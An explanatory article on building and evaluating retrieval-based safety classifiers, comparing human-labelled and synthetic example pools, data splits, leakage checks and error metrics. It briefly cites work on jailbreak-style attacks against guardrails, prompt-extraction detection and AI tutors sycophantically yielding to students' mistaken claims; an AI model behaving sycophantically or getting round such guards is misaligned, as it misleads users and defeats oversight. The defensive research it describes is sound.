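# Human-labelled and synthetic examples as reference points for in-context safety classification

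## How retrieved examples help a model classify unsafe content

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that labels text safe or unsafe under a stated policy. The text may be a user's prompt to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply or a social network post. Many classifiers are trained for this task on labelled data. A general language model can do it without that training if its prompt contains the policy, a few correctly labelled examples and the new text to judge. This method is called in-context classification, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each input, a retrieval step selects the examples from a stored set of labelled texts called the example pool.

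People may write and label the texts in a pool of examples, or a language model may write them to order. Experimenters often assume that the best possible pool is human-labelled text from the same source as the test data, and that machine-written text is a cheap substitute that should do worse. Testing that assumption requires understanding what the examples do inside the prompt.

### From a request to a verdict

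Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Which cleaning products make a toxic gas if you mix them in a small bathroom?" (This request and the similar examples below are invented.) A worried parent or someone who means to hurt a flatmate could ask this. A policy against "instructions for causing physical harm" does not make clear whether the request should be classified as unsafe.

The system first passes the request to an embedding model, which turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Every text in the pool already has a vector. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 when they point the same way. The system then retrieves the nearest entries. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), for example, retrieves the two nearest safe examples and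 the two nearest unsafe ones. For the bathroom request, the safe examples might include "Is it dangerous to use bleach after a descaler?" and the unsafe ones "How do I gas my flatmate with things from under the sink?"

Next, the system adds these texts and their labels to the prompt, followed by the new request, and asks the model to classify the request. The labels show that a question about the danger was allowed but a stated wish to use it on someone was not, so the bathroom request is probably allowed too.

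The model can give its verdict as a word or a number. The guard prompt in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) lists the policy's categories and requires "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of the answer. Other systems use the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe", or use a model trained to return a score directly, as *Shieldstral* (2026) does for a policy question in the prompt. With a score, the operator can choose a threshold for flagging and change it later.

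A guard that stores only attacks tends to refuse harmless requests that resemble them, so it can help to retrieve safe examples as well. Each memory entry in *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pairs the conditions for blocking a kind of request with the conditions for allowing its harmless look-alike. On AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents accept harmful tasks, this guard refused 7–14% of the benign tasks, while earlier guards with adaptive memories refused 28–53%. The pairing may not account for the whole gap, because MEMBRANE also filters out irrelevant entries after retrieval.

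The labels on the examples also matter. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) studied online texts that advertise drugs, gambling and other illicit goods, and ran most of their prompt tests on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Removing the labels from the examples raised the share of harmless texts that the model flagged from 8% to 42%, and the model then did worse than with no examples at all. The model also flagged more texts when the illicit examples came last, next to the text it was judging. Shuffling the examples changed the results noticeably when there were eight of them, but had almost no effect when there were 64.

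Choosing the nearest examples does not reliably improve classification. In the same experiments, retrieval by shared words or by embedding beat random choice, most clearly with eight examples or fewer. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, found the reverse on 1,000 randomly sampled posts from the social network Bluesky. Taken together, their ten models wrongly flagged 17.2% of harmless posts with random examples and 28.7% with the nearest ones. The rate was lowest, at 13.6%, with "prototypical" examples, which are those closest to the average post under each label.

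The make-up of that pool may explain the result. Unsafe examples outnumbered safe ones by at least two to one in every prompt, and the safe ones came from verified accounts of organisations such as newsrooms, universities and public bodies. A prompt for classifying a coarse joke between friends would therefore include the most similar posts that Bluesky had labelled "rude", but no harmless coarse jokes for comparison. "Rude" was the most common false alarm. So the finding is evidence against nearest-neighbour retrieval from an unbalanced pool, but weaker evidence about retrieval from a balanced one.

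### Editing the pool instead of retraining

The main practical advantage of this design is that it can be updated quickly. Someone can relabel the affected entries when a company changes its rules on household chemicals, or add examples of a new attack when it appears. Chen and colleagues put the delay at minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining. The system in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) adds attacks it has missed to its own knowledge base, and its average detection rate reached 0.800 after 90 adversarial prompts.

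That advantage has shrunk. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a largely automatic pipeline that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, now uses to retrain its guardrail. An update for a new threat takes 16–24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared to 40–90 hours for the manual process. They also object that a memory of past attacks cannot contain attacks nobody has seen yet, and that it generalises weakly to variants. The first objection also applies to some degree to their own pipeline, which starts from at least 30 examples of a confirmed failure.

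Retrieval can also save training data, though less than it first appears. Wu and colleagues got a model to perform nearly as well with 200 examples in the prompt as it did when fine-tuned on 4,480. But retrieval chose a different 200 for each text, apparently from the same training set, so people still had to label far more than 200. Longer prompts are also slower and more expensive. On Bluesky posts, many of which contain images, one open model ran about 6.5 times slower with examples than with a detailed written policy.

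### The conditions under comparison

To find out what a pool contributes, an experimenter runs one classifier on one test set several times and changes only the examples.

| Condition | What the prompt contains besides the policy and the new text | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No-example baseline | Nothing | What the model can do from the policy alone |
| Random examples | Labelled texts picked from a pool without regard to the input | The effect of having examples at all, apart from their relevance |
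| Synthetic pool | Retrieved texts that a model wrote, whoever labelled them | What a team can gain without collecting human texts |
| Matched human pool | Retrieved human-labelled texts held out from the same distribution as the test set | What closely fitting human data add |

The random examples should come from the same pool as the retrieved ones. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of retrieval with the effect of the examples' source. An early synthetic pool appears in *PrimeGuard* (2024), where the guard model writes its own examples in advance from a taxonomy of risks and intentions.

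The policy text has to stay the same across all four conditions, because otherwise the same examples can look useful or worthless depending on which policy text they are compared with. In the Bluesky study, Majumdar and colleagues saved room by giving the models only short label definitions alongside the examples. Adding prototypical examples to those definitions helped the strongest models, but the best model did no better with the examples than with the full written policy.

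Let S(P) be the classifier's score on a fixed test set when it retrieves examples from pool P. Calling the matched human pool H an upper bound means claiming that S(P) ≤ S(H) for every other pool P. Calling the synthetic pool G a lower bound means claiming that any human pool worth collecting will score at least S(G), since a team can generate G without collecting anything.

The definitions of the pools do not guarantee that the matched human pool, H, gives the best attainable score or that the machine-written pool, G, scores below H. The best attainable score is the maximum of S(P) over all possible pools, and H is one of those pools, so its measured score is a lower bound on that maximum. People expect S(H) to be near the maximum because H's texts resemble the test data, which is an empirical reason. G could score higher than H if its examples are clearer, or below the no-example baseline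 if they mislead the classifier. Both pools are reference conditions for comparing other results, which may fall between the two scores or outside them.

### Which data "in-distribution" refers to

Data are in-distribution when they come from the same source and period as some other data, but papers differ in which other data they use for this comparison. Chen and colleagues call a pool of examples in-distribution if it matches their classifier's training data, even if it doesn't match the test data. On a test set from a different source, this pool gave a score of 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding examples that matched the test data raised the score to 0.791.

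"Hold-out" is also ambiguous. In many experiments it means a part of one dataset that the experimenters set aside. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), the hold-out set is 42,899 examples built from two outside benchmarks to test the classifiers on out-of-distribution data. A pool that matched that study's training data would not match its hold-out set, so a matched pool of human-labelled examples should be one that matches the test data.

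### Reading the error rates

The invented table below shows a classifier's decisions on 1,000 texts, of which 100 are unsafe.

| Invented example | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe texts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false negative rate is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier passes as safe, here 20/100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags, here 45/900, or 5%. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that it flags, here 80/100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, here 80/125, or 64%.

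Precision depends strongly on how rare unsafe texts are. Human annotators judged only 2.7% of the randomly sampled Bluesky posts unsafe. If the invented classifier kept its two error rates on these posts, it would catch about 22 of the 27 unsafe posts in every thousand and wrongly flag about 49 safe ones. Its precision would fall to roughly 31%, far below what it would be on a test set that is half unsafe.

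All these figures describe a single threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 50 unsafe texts and flags 5 safe ones, for 91% precision and 50% recall, while a looser one catches 95 unsafe texts and flags 225 safe ones, for 30% precision and 95% recall. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve. AUPRC, the area under that curve, runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how well the scores separate unsafe texts from safe ones. A classifier that scored texts at random would have a precision equal to the share of unsafe texts, so its AUPRC would be about 0.10 on the invented set and about 0.027 on the Bluesky sample. AUPRC values are therefore not comparable between test sets with different shares of unsafe texts. Computing AUPRC also requires a score, because a one-word verdict gives only one point on the curve.

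Papers often also report F1, which is normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall. By that definition, the invented table has an F1 of 0.71. Choi and colleagues instead define F1 as the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of benign requests admitted, which gives 0.87 for the same table.

### Letting the cases vote

A system can classify a post from retrieved examples without a language model reading them. In *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model condenses each post into a structured summary that keeps its most telling phrases, and the system retrieves the 16 most similar stored cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and if the new post meets it, the case counts as one vote for its label. The system assigns the label with the most votes. If no case qualifies, it sends the post to a human.

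Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women and kept 5,000 for testing. A policy revision changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. After moderators updated the case library, the average precision of Lu and colleagues' method fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. A version of Class-RAG, in which a fine-tuned model reads the retrieved cases, fell from 79.5% to 66.0%, perhaps because fine-tuning had encoded the old policy in the model's weights.

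Because the retrieved cases decide the verdict directly by vote, the composition of the pool affects the results. The average F1 over the four risk levels rose from 64.0% with 1,000 cases to 83.8% with 40,000. It dropped to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5% when three quarters of the cases belonged to clusters of near-duplicates. A language model that reads the examples may reduce these effects, but a fair comparison of human and synthetic examples should still use pools of equal size and label balance and report how repetitive each pool is. The voting design also lacks one of the four conditions, the no-example baseline needed to measure a gain, because it sends every post to a human when the pool is empty.

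## Building a human-labelled pool that matches the test data

A human-labelled pool that matches the test data is likely to contain texts close to each new input, and its labels follow the same rules as the test set's. There is evidence that both similarities help.

### Whether closer examples help

*Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test, which concerned chatbots' replies rather than classification. The prompt included sample conversations in which one person says something offensive and the other answers constructively. These were chosen from a pool of about 42,000 such conversations in the ProsocialDialog dataset, either at random, by shared words (using the BM25 ranking formula) or by embedding. A separate classifier judged each new reply. When the test conversations also came from ProsocialDialog, both kinds of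 retrieval produced safe replies more often than random choice did. On DiaSafety, a different collection of provocations, BM25 did not clearly beat random choice. This may be because the pool did not match the test data, or because the DiaSafety inputs are single remarks, which give a retriever little text to match.

The mismatched pool still helped. The small model OPT-6.7B gave safe replies to 77.6% of the DiaSafety inputs with ten samples chosen by embedding, up from 57.8% with no samples. Toxicity also fell substantially when the pool held only ten conversations. A retriever has almost no choice in a pool that small, so much of the benefit probably came from having any good examples at all.

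Wu and colleagues tested classification directly, with a pool that matched the test set. Half of their 5,600 texts were illicit and half harmless, with equal numbers from Twitter and search results. They used a fifth of the texts as the test set and the rest as the pool. Retrieved examples worked better than randomly chosen ones. This advantage shrank in longer prompts when there were two labels, but stayed large when the model had to choose among 13. With 200 retrieved examples, the model wrongly flagged fewer harmless texts than the best fine-tuned version (5.8% against 8.2%) but missed more illicit ones (5.3% against 1.2%).

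In their most useful experiment for pool-building, they left one illicit category at a time out of the examples. Each prompt held 64 randomly chosen examples, half of them harmless. Every test text belonged to the omitted category, so the figures below, for five of the twelve categories, are recall.

| Category of the test texts | No examples | Examples from other categories only | A few examples of this category included |
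|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 90.1% | 95.5% | 94.6% |
| Fraud | 51.2% | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| Weapons | 66.0% | 79.3% | 93.9% |
| Surrogacy | 75.0% | 76.4% | 98.8% |
| Illegal marketing | 72.6% | 62.7% | 91.8% |

Pools that included examples from the category being tested beat the no-example baseline in all twelve cases. Without those examples, three categories fell below the baseline, so a pool with a gap can be worse than no pool. For hacking and drugs, however, pools without the category did nearly as well as pools with it, or better.

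The similarity of examples to the input also matters more for some kinds of label than for others. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, replaced the retrieved examples with less similar ones that had the same labels. Accuracy fell for sorting requests by what the user wanted, but hardly changed for naming the emotion in a comment. Safety policies contain both kinds of label. Drug sales have a recognisable subject, while harassment depends largely on tone, so a matched pool may help more with drug sales.

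### What the theory supports

The standard argument for matching comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which deals with classifiers that learn from one source of data and then have to work on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every classifier h in a fixed class,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the classifier's error rate on the source, which supplies the training data, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the target, where it will be used. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on source texts and how often it disagrees on target texts. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. When the divergence is estimated from samples,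 the theorem adds a term for sampling error.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds that on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these bounds gives the result.

As an invented example, suppose the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 20 percentage points and λ is 4%. The target error is then at most 29%. If the source data came from the same distribution as the target data, the divergence would be about zero and the limit on target error would fall to 9%. Using one policy for both sets of labels also keeps λ small, because no classifier can match two sets of labels that contradict each other.

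This is a good reason to match, but it doesn't make the matched pool an upper limit on performance. The theorem gives only an upper bound on a classifier's error, so a classifier with a bound of 29% may make fewer errors than one with a bound of 9%. The theorem also applies to a fixed class of classifiers, and the divergence can be estimated from samples only if that class has limited complexity. It is unclear what that class would be for a large language model whose examples change with every input. Such a model also relies on what it learned in pretraining. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) gives an error bound for in-context learning that also depends on how far the test prompt is from those in the pretraining data.

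*Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer analysis that fits retrieval better. It models the classifier as a majority vote among the retrieved examples and separates two kinds of mismatch between the pool and the target data. If the texts differ but the same text would have the same correct label in both, the error bound only gets a larger constant, and retrieving more examples from a large enough pool can still shrink the bound towards the best achievable error. If the pool's labels are unreliable for a share ε of target texts, an extra error of up to ε can remain however large the pool is, and no method that learns from the pool alone can guarantee an extra error below ε/2. A safety classifier also has the policy text in its prompt, which might correct some of these errors.

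Zhu and colleagues tested this by predicting one person's sentiment ratings for sentences that many people had rated, often differently. Retrieving examples from only that person's ratings worked best, and results got steadily worse as the pool included more ratings from other people. Moving from a 4-billion-parameter model to a 27-billion-parameter one did not remove the problem. A small pool with the right labels can therefore work better than a larger one, so building a pool starts with the policy.

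### Policy, sample and labels

The policy has to be final before anyone labels a text, and it should explicitly settle borderline cases. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI did this for its moderation classifier. The team divided broad categories into subcategories by severity and held regular calibration sessions on ambiguous texts and on cases where annotators and internal auditors disagreed. If a session changes a rule, someone has to revisit the labels that depended on the old one.

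The next step is to sample from the source that the test is meant to represent, such as last month's prompts to one chatbot. Unsafe texts are rare, however. In one of OpenAI's experiments, only 0.09% of randomly sampled texts involved self-harm, so finding 200 would mean labelling about 220,000 texts. OpenAI therefore combined random texts with texts that the current classifier scored high and texts that it scored near 0.5, where it was least certain. This raised the share of self-harm texts to 1.85%, so finding 200 would take about 11,000 labelled texts. The share of texts with any undesired label rose from 3.4% to about 40%.

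A sample enriched this way does not have the same mix as the traffic, and it under-represents unsafe texts that the current classifier passes with high confidence. The pool and the test set can still match if both come from the same enriched sample. To estimate precision in real use, the experimenter also needs either a random sample or a record of each text's chance of selection to reweight the results.

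At least two people should then label each text independently, and a third should settle disagreements using the policy. The original votes are worth keeping because annotator disagreement affects how to interpret the final scores. Labelling should come before the texts are split into the pool and the test set, so that the same people apply the same standards to both without knowing which is which.

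Checks on label quality also have to account for how rare unsafe texts are. If 97% of texts are safe, annotators and auditors will agree almost all the time even if the annotators miss most of the unsafe ones. Markov and colleagues instead audited, for each category, ten texts that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. To find mislabelled texts, they split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, used it to score the other half, and flagged texts where the model and the label disagreed. They audited a random portion of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the flagged texts.

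The same check would suit an example pool, where a wrong label can cause repeated errors because the retriever will select that example for every input that resembles it.

### Splitting without leaving near-copies on both sides

Dividing the labelled texts at random often leaves almost the same text in the pool and the test set. Attackers reuse templates, spammers post the same advertisement with a new phone number, and dataset builders run one question through many models. *Do Encoders Suffice?* puts every row with the same question on the same side of the split, while keeping the proportions of harmful and safe rows similar. In its data, the same harmful question appears up to 16 times, once for each model that answered it, and again under different attack techniques.

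Near-copies are an especially serious problem for retrieval. A trained classifier may not remember one text among thousands, but a retriever looks for the closest match and puts it in the prompt with its label. When Wu and colleagues hid an exact copy of the test text, with its correct label, among up to 127 unrelated examples, three of the four models tested stayed almost perfectly accurate. If the pool contains near-copies of test texts, a score can therefore reflect copying more than judgement. Wu and colleagues do not describe any check for near-copies between their own pool and test set, and illicit advertisements are often formulaic, so their main results may be somewhat too high.

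A simple measure of the problem is the leakage rate, the fraction of test items that have a near-copy in the pool. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) reports this rate for photographs of discarded data-centre hardware, with the training set in place of a pool. The rate was 0.75 for a random split and 0 when each group of near-duplicates was kept on the same side of the split.

One way to form such groups for text is to compare short runs of words. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures the resemblance of two texts as the number of three-word runs they share divided by the number of distinct three-word runs across both. It links two texts if their resemblance is at least 0.5, groups all texts connected by a chain of links into a cluster, and puts each whole cluster into one split. A later check still found eight pairs of texts on opposite sides of a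 split. One pair was in a dataset where the new split had reused part of an older one, so clustering has to cover all the data at once.

This method can miss near-copies among short texts. For example, if "flatmate" is changed to "neighbour" in the invented request "How do I scare my flatmate into moving out", each version has seven three-word runs, and they share four. Their resemblance is 4/10, which is below the threshold. Embeddings can catch such pairs, so it makes sense to use both methods.

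Experimenters can also group the texts in other ways, and each measures something different.

| Split by | What stays together | What the test score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Near-copies of the same text | Performance on new texts from the same source |
| Author | Everything from one person or account | Performance on people who are absent from the pool |
| Attack family | Every text built on one technique or template | Performance on an unfamiliar technique |
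| Date | Everything before a cut-off date, which goes into the pool | Performance on later traffic |

Whether test examples should come from the same sources as the pool depends on what the classifier will face. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of 128 standard time-series datasets, found 41 whose test sets were not independent of the training data. In 24 of them, the cause was how shared sources were handled, such as putting recordings of one person in both the training and test sets. That is a fault if the system must work on new people, but if it has to recognise people in its training data, the test needs new recordings of those same people. Similarly, if a few accounts write most of the abuse on a forum, there may be good reason to test on authors who are already in the pool.

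Splitting by attack family or date deliberately makes the pool less like the test data. For example, a pool with no role-play attacks does not match a test set full of them. The main split for the matched human pool should therefore be by cluster, with the other splits used as separate tests. *The Model's Tell* (2026), on detecting attempts to extract confidential text from a model, uses this kind of design. Its four test sets combine familiar or new attacks with familiar or new content. Comparing results across them shows whether a drop in performance comes from new attacks or new content.

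Splitting by family requires enough families, because with only five or six attack families, the result would depend heavily on which ones ended up in the test set. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors give in to students' mistaken claims, splits its 60 families of trick questions per subject into 18 for development and 42 for testing. For attacks that arrive in bursts, *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026), a paper on network security, recommends also splitting by whole attack session, since records from one session resemble each other.

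### Checking whether the pool is too close or too far

After splitting, the experimenter should measure how close each test text is to the pool. For example, in *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model that checks the actions of AI agents, then looked for overlap between its training data and five test benchmarks. They embedded every text, found the nearest training example for each test example and recorded the cosine similarity. They reported the share of test examples whose similarity was below 0.90 and below 0.80.

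The similarity between test and training examples depended on which part of the text Zheng and colleagues compared. For users' instructions alone, at least 99.7% of the test examples in every benchmark had similarity scores below 0.90, and between 75% and 98% were below 0.80. For descriptions of the agents' tools, the share below 0.90 was as low as 71% on one benchmark. Two email tools will have similar descriptions whoever wrote them, so this overlap did not prove that the accuracy scores were inflated. To test whether they were, Zheng and colleagues removed every training example with a tool description more than 0.90 similar to one in the benchmarks, which cut the training data from 3,000 examples to 2,814. After retraining, accuracy fell on one of four benchmarks, but the average across all four rose from 79.2% to 80.9%, so the overlap had probably not inflated the results much.

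The same procedure works for an example pool, and it takes less work because nothing needs retraining. The experimenter finds each test text's nearest neighbour in the pool, removes pool entries above the similarity threshold, runs the classifier again and reports both scores. The 0.90 threshold may not suit another embedding model, because different models give different similarities for the same pair of texts. Reading a few dozen pairs on either side of a proposed threshold will show whether it separates copies from texts that merely share a subject. The similarity between the pool's own entries is also useful to know. In StepGuard's larger training set, the average similarity between an instruction and its nearest neighbour in the same set was 0.83, while for the test instructions it was between 0.65 and 0.74.

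Passing this check does not rule out every shortcut. The dataset in *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) had no detected exact or semantic overlap between its training, development and test sets, but individual words and the template behind a text still helped to predict the text's label.

The opposite problem is a pool that differs too much from the test set. Ben-David and colleagues describe a way to check for this without safety labels, by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If e₁ and e₂ are its error rates on equal-sized samples from each set, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − e₁ − e₂). This is 0 when both error rates are 50%, which is no better than chance, and 2 when the classifier separates the sets perfectly. On Amazon reviews, a version of this estimate tracked how much accuracy fell when a classifier was trained on reviews of one kind of product and tested on another.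 A high value is a reason to check which features the classifier uses to separate the sets, since they may only be cues to the source, such as formatting.

### Choosing what to store

The pool can leave out some of the labelled texts on its side of the split. The experiments on illicit advertising suggest covering every category in the policy, even if some get only a few examples. Near-copies waste space in the prompt, so one or two from each cluster are usually enough. The experimenter should make these choices using a third, separate set of texts, because trying several selections on the test set and keeping the best would make the matched pool look better than it is.

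Markov and colleagues found that adding public academic datasets can help at the start, when there is little other data, but may hurt once there are enough properly labelled examples. They compared three training sets, each containing the one before, and tested the resulting classifiers on OpenAI's traffic. The table gives the AUPRC for four of their eight categories.

| Category | About 90,000 public texts | With 69,000 curated synthetic texts added | With 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic also added |
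|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The texts from the target source made by far the largest difference, although they were added last and increased the total amount of data. The comparison does not isolate the harm from academic data because it included no model trained only on OpenAI's traffic. But the team found that the classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful examples were short tweets from academic datasets.

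Ben-David and colleagues' theory predicts a similar turning point. With values chosen to resemble their review data, once there are about 3,130 labelled examples from the target, using only those examples gives the best bound, however much outside data is available. That number applies to their simple classifiers and is little help in deciding how large an example pool should be.

Both results concern training, where every example affects the model. In retrieval, outside texts that resemble none of the inputs are rarely selected, so they do little harm. The risk comes from outside texts that resemble the inputs but were labelled under another policy, because these can displace correctly labelled examples in the prompt. For instance, a public dataset might label all profanity toxic, while the policy under test allows it between friends. Outside data should therefore be kept in a separate test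 condition, or relabelled under the current policy before being added to the pool. Each entry should also include its source, date and policy version, which makes it easier to find outdated entries and estimate the cost of refreshing the pool.

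## When the matched human pool is not the ceiling

Even a carefully built matched pool may not give the best attainable score. People disagree about labels, and the nearest examples are not always the most useful. Examples can also teach a model to recognise where a text came from instead of whether it is harmful, and the benchmark that the pool matches may differ from real traffic. An experimenter can check for each of these problems.

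### People disagree about the labels

A classifier's score measures how well its verdicts agree with human labels, so errors and disagreements in those labels limit what the score can show. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) measured such disagreement by having two oncologists independently grade 200 queries, 90 typed by patients into the search box of a Czech cancer centre's website and 110 written by machine. The oncologists graded each query from 0 to 2 on three scales. Medical urgency runs from no urgent physical problem to an emergency that needs an ambulance, and psychological urgency runs from no distress to suicidal intent. Topic sensitivity depends only on the subject, not the tone, and runs from appointments to prognosis and the end of life.

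The study measures agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of queries that one rater graded i and the other graded j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater used each grade. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and a two-grade difference counts four times as much as a one-grade difference. Suppose both raters give grade 0 to half the queries, grade 1 to 30% and grade 2 to 20%, which makes the sum in the denominator 1.22. If they differ by one grade on 20% of the queries and agree on the rest, κ = 1 − 0.20/1.22 = 0.84. If those differences are two grades instead, κ = 1 − 0.80/1.22 = 0.34.

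The table gives the results for the real queries.

| Scale | Agreement between the two oncologists | GPT-5.4 against the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Psychological urgency | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0.82 | 0.84 |

On two scales, GPT-5.4 agreed with the final labels more than the two oncologists agreed with each other. This is possible because the team settled the final labels by reviewing every disagreement, so those labels should contain fewer errors than either oncologist's own grades.

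A model's score can exceed the rate at which two annotators agree. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of texts correctly as safe or unsafe, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of texts. A perfect classifier would match 90% of one annotator's labels and about 97% of the majority votes of three such annotators. Errors in the labels still keep its score below 100%.

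A difference of 0.02 on about 90 queries is well within sampling error, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.4 grades better than the doctors. Řeháček and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to pick and provisionally grade the queries, and replaced some of those on which a smaller model from the same family disagreed with it. This may have made the test easier for GPT-5.4.

Some disagreements come from a gap in the policy. The oncologists differed on 101 topic-sensitivity grades, and 100 of those disagreements were about whether an acute physical emergency makes a topic sensitive. The team settled them with one written rule, and the agreement of 0.82 was calculated after that step. A pool labelled before the rule existed would have contained both answers to the same question.

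Other disagreements reflect who the annotators are. *Learning from Disagreement* (Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) describes a set of Brexit tweets that six people labelled for hate speech. Three were Muslim immigrants and students, the group the tweets targeted, and three were Western researchers. Annotators agreed more within each group than across all six. Whenever the groups split completely, the targeted group called the tweet hateful and the researchers did not. More careful checking will not remove that difference, so someone has to decide whose judgement the policy should follow.

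Disagreement can also be large compared with the number of unsafe texts. On the 1,000 random Bluesky posts, the two annotators in the study by Majumdar and colleagues initially disagreed on 31, while only 27 ended up labelled unsafe. In a second dataset that Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco used, five people labelled each tweet as offensive or not, and all five agreed on only 43% of tweets. The shares of 4–1 and 3–2 votes imply that a randomly chosen annotator matched the majority about 83% of the time, even with their own vote counted in it.

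To check for this problem, the experimenter can ask new annotators to relabel a few hundred test texts without seeing the existing labels or the classifier's verdicts. Their score against the existing labels shows how well a careful person does on the same test. The experimenter can also compare the pools separately on texts where all annotators agreed and texts where they didn't. If the matched pool gives better results only on the disputed texts, the model may be learning one group's labelling habits and scoring higher because the test labels reflect the same habits.

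Among the 79,658 distinct searches in the cancer centre's logs, Řeháček and colleagues found only 28 queries with the highest medical urgency and two with the highest psychological urgency. They kept all 30 for evaluation, so they had a model write the severe training queries. A human-labelled pool from the same logs would also have lacked severe examples. The 0.96 agreement on psychological urgency is weak evidence of agreement on suicidal queries, because the real queries included so few of them.

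### The nearest examples are not always the best

A pool's score depends on how the system chooses examples from it, so we write the score of pool P under selection rule r as S(P, r). The matched human pool H can score badly under one rule and well under another.

In the Bluesky study, where the nearest examples caused the most false alarms, much of the increase came from the label "rude". Across the ten models, false alarms for that label rose from 523 with prototypical examples to 1,247 with the nearest ones. Individual models also had trouble with other labels. Gemma 3, for instance, wrongly labelled 176 posts as sexual with the nearest examples, up from 30. Gemini 3.5 was far less affected and made between 4 and 23 false alarms under each rule.

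Two features of the experiment may have made these errors more common. First, the open models judged each post in three separate calls, for sexual, graphic and hostile content, and the system flagged the post if any call returned an unsafe label. If each call independently flagged 5% of harmless posts, the system would wrongly flag about 14% of them. Second, the labels on the examples came from Bluesky's moderation service, while the researchers labelled the test posts themselves. In a sample of posts with Bluesky's harm labels, the researchers judged only 83.7% to be unsafe. By the test's standard, roughly one in six "unsafe" examples may have had the wrong label, so the human pool was not fully matched to the test.

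Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) found in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* that the best way to choose examples can depend on the pool. They tested three small open models on toxic comments, spam text messages and negative film reviews. When each dataset had its own pool, Llama 3.1 8B did about equally well with the nearest examples, balanced by label, and with random ones (average F1 of 0.970 and 0.967). When they merged the datasets and asked only whether a text was harmful, the best F1 was 0.918 with random examples and 0.863 with the nearest ones. The nearest examples did better in short prompts, but random ones overtook them as the number of examples grew. They suggest that variety matters more than closeness once the prompt has room for many examples.

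Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco chose examples by how much annotators disagreed about them. They tested six open models on five datasets of sexist, hateful or offensive posts, with ten examples of each label in the prompt. They used a statistical tool called MACE to estimate the probability p that each text was toxic, based on the annotators' votes and apparent reliability. They measured uncertainty as entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 when the label is certain and about 0.693 when both labels are equally likely. They compared random examples with "difficult" ones, which had the highest entropy, and "ambiguous" ones, whose entropy was close to the median.

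The ambiguous examples gave the best average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels), at 0.683. But the difficult examples reached 0.681 when shuffled, and random examples averaged about 0.67. Random examples did best on posts from the social network Gab, and difficult ones did best on the Brexit tweets. The order of the examples changed the averages about as much as the choice of examples did.

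The name "ambiguous" is also misleading. In four of the five datasets the median entropy was below 0.08, which means MACE gave the label a probability above 98%. The examples near the median were therefore mostly clear, typical cases, much like the prototypical posts that worked best on Bluesky. So the study offers little support for filling a prompt with borderline texts.

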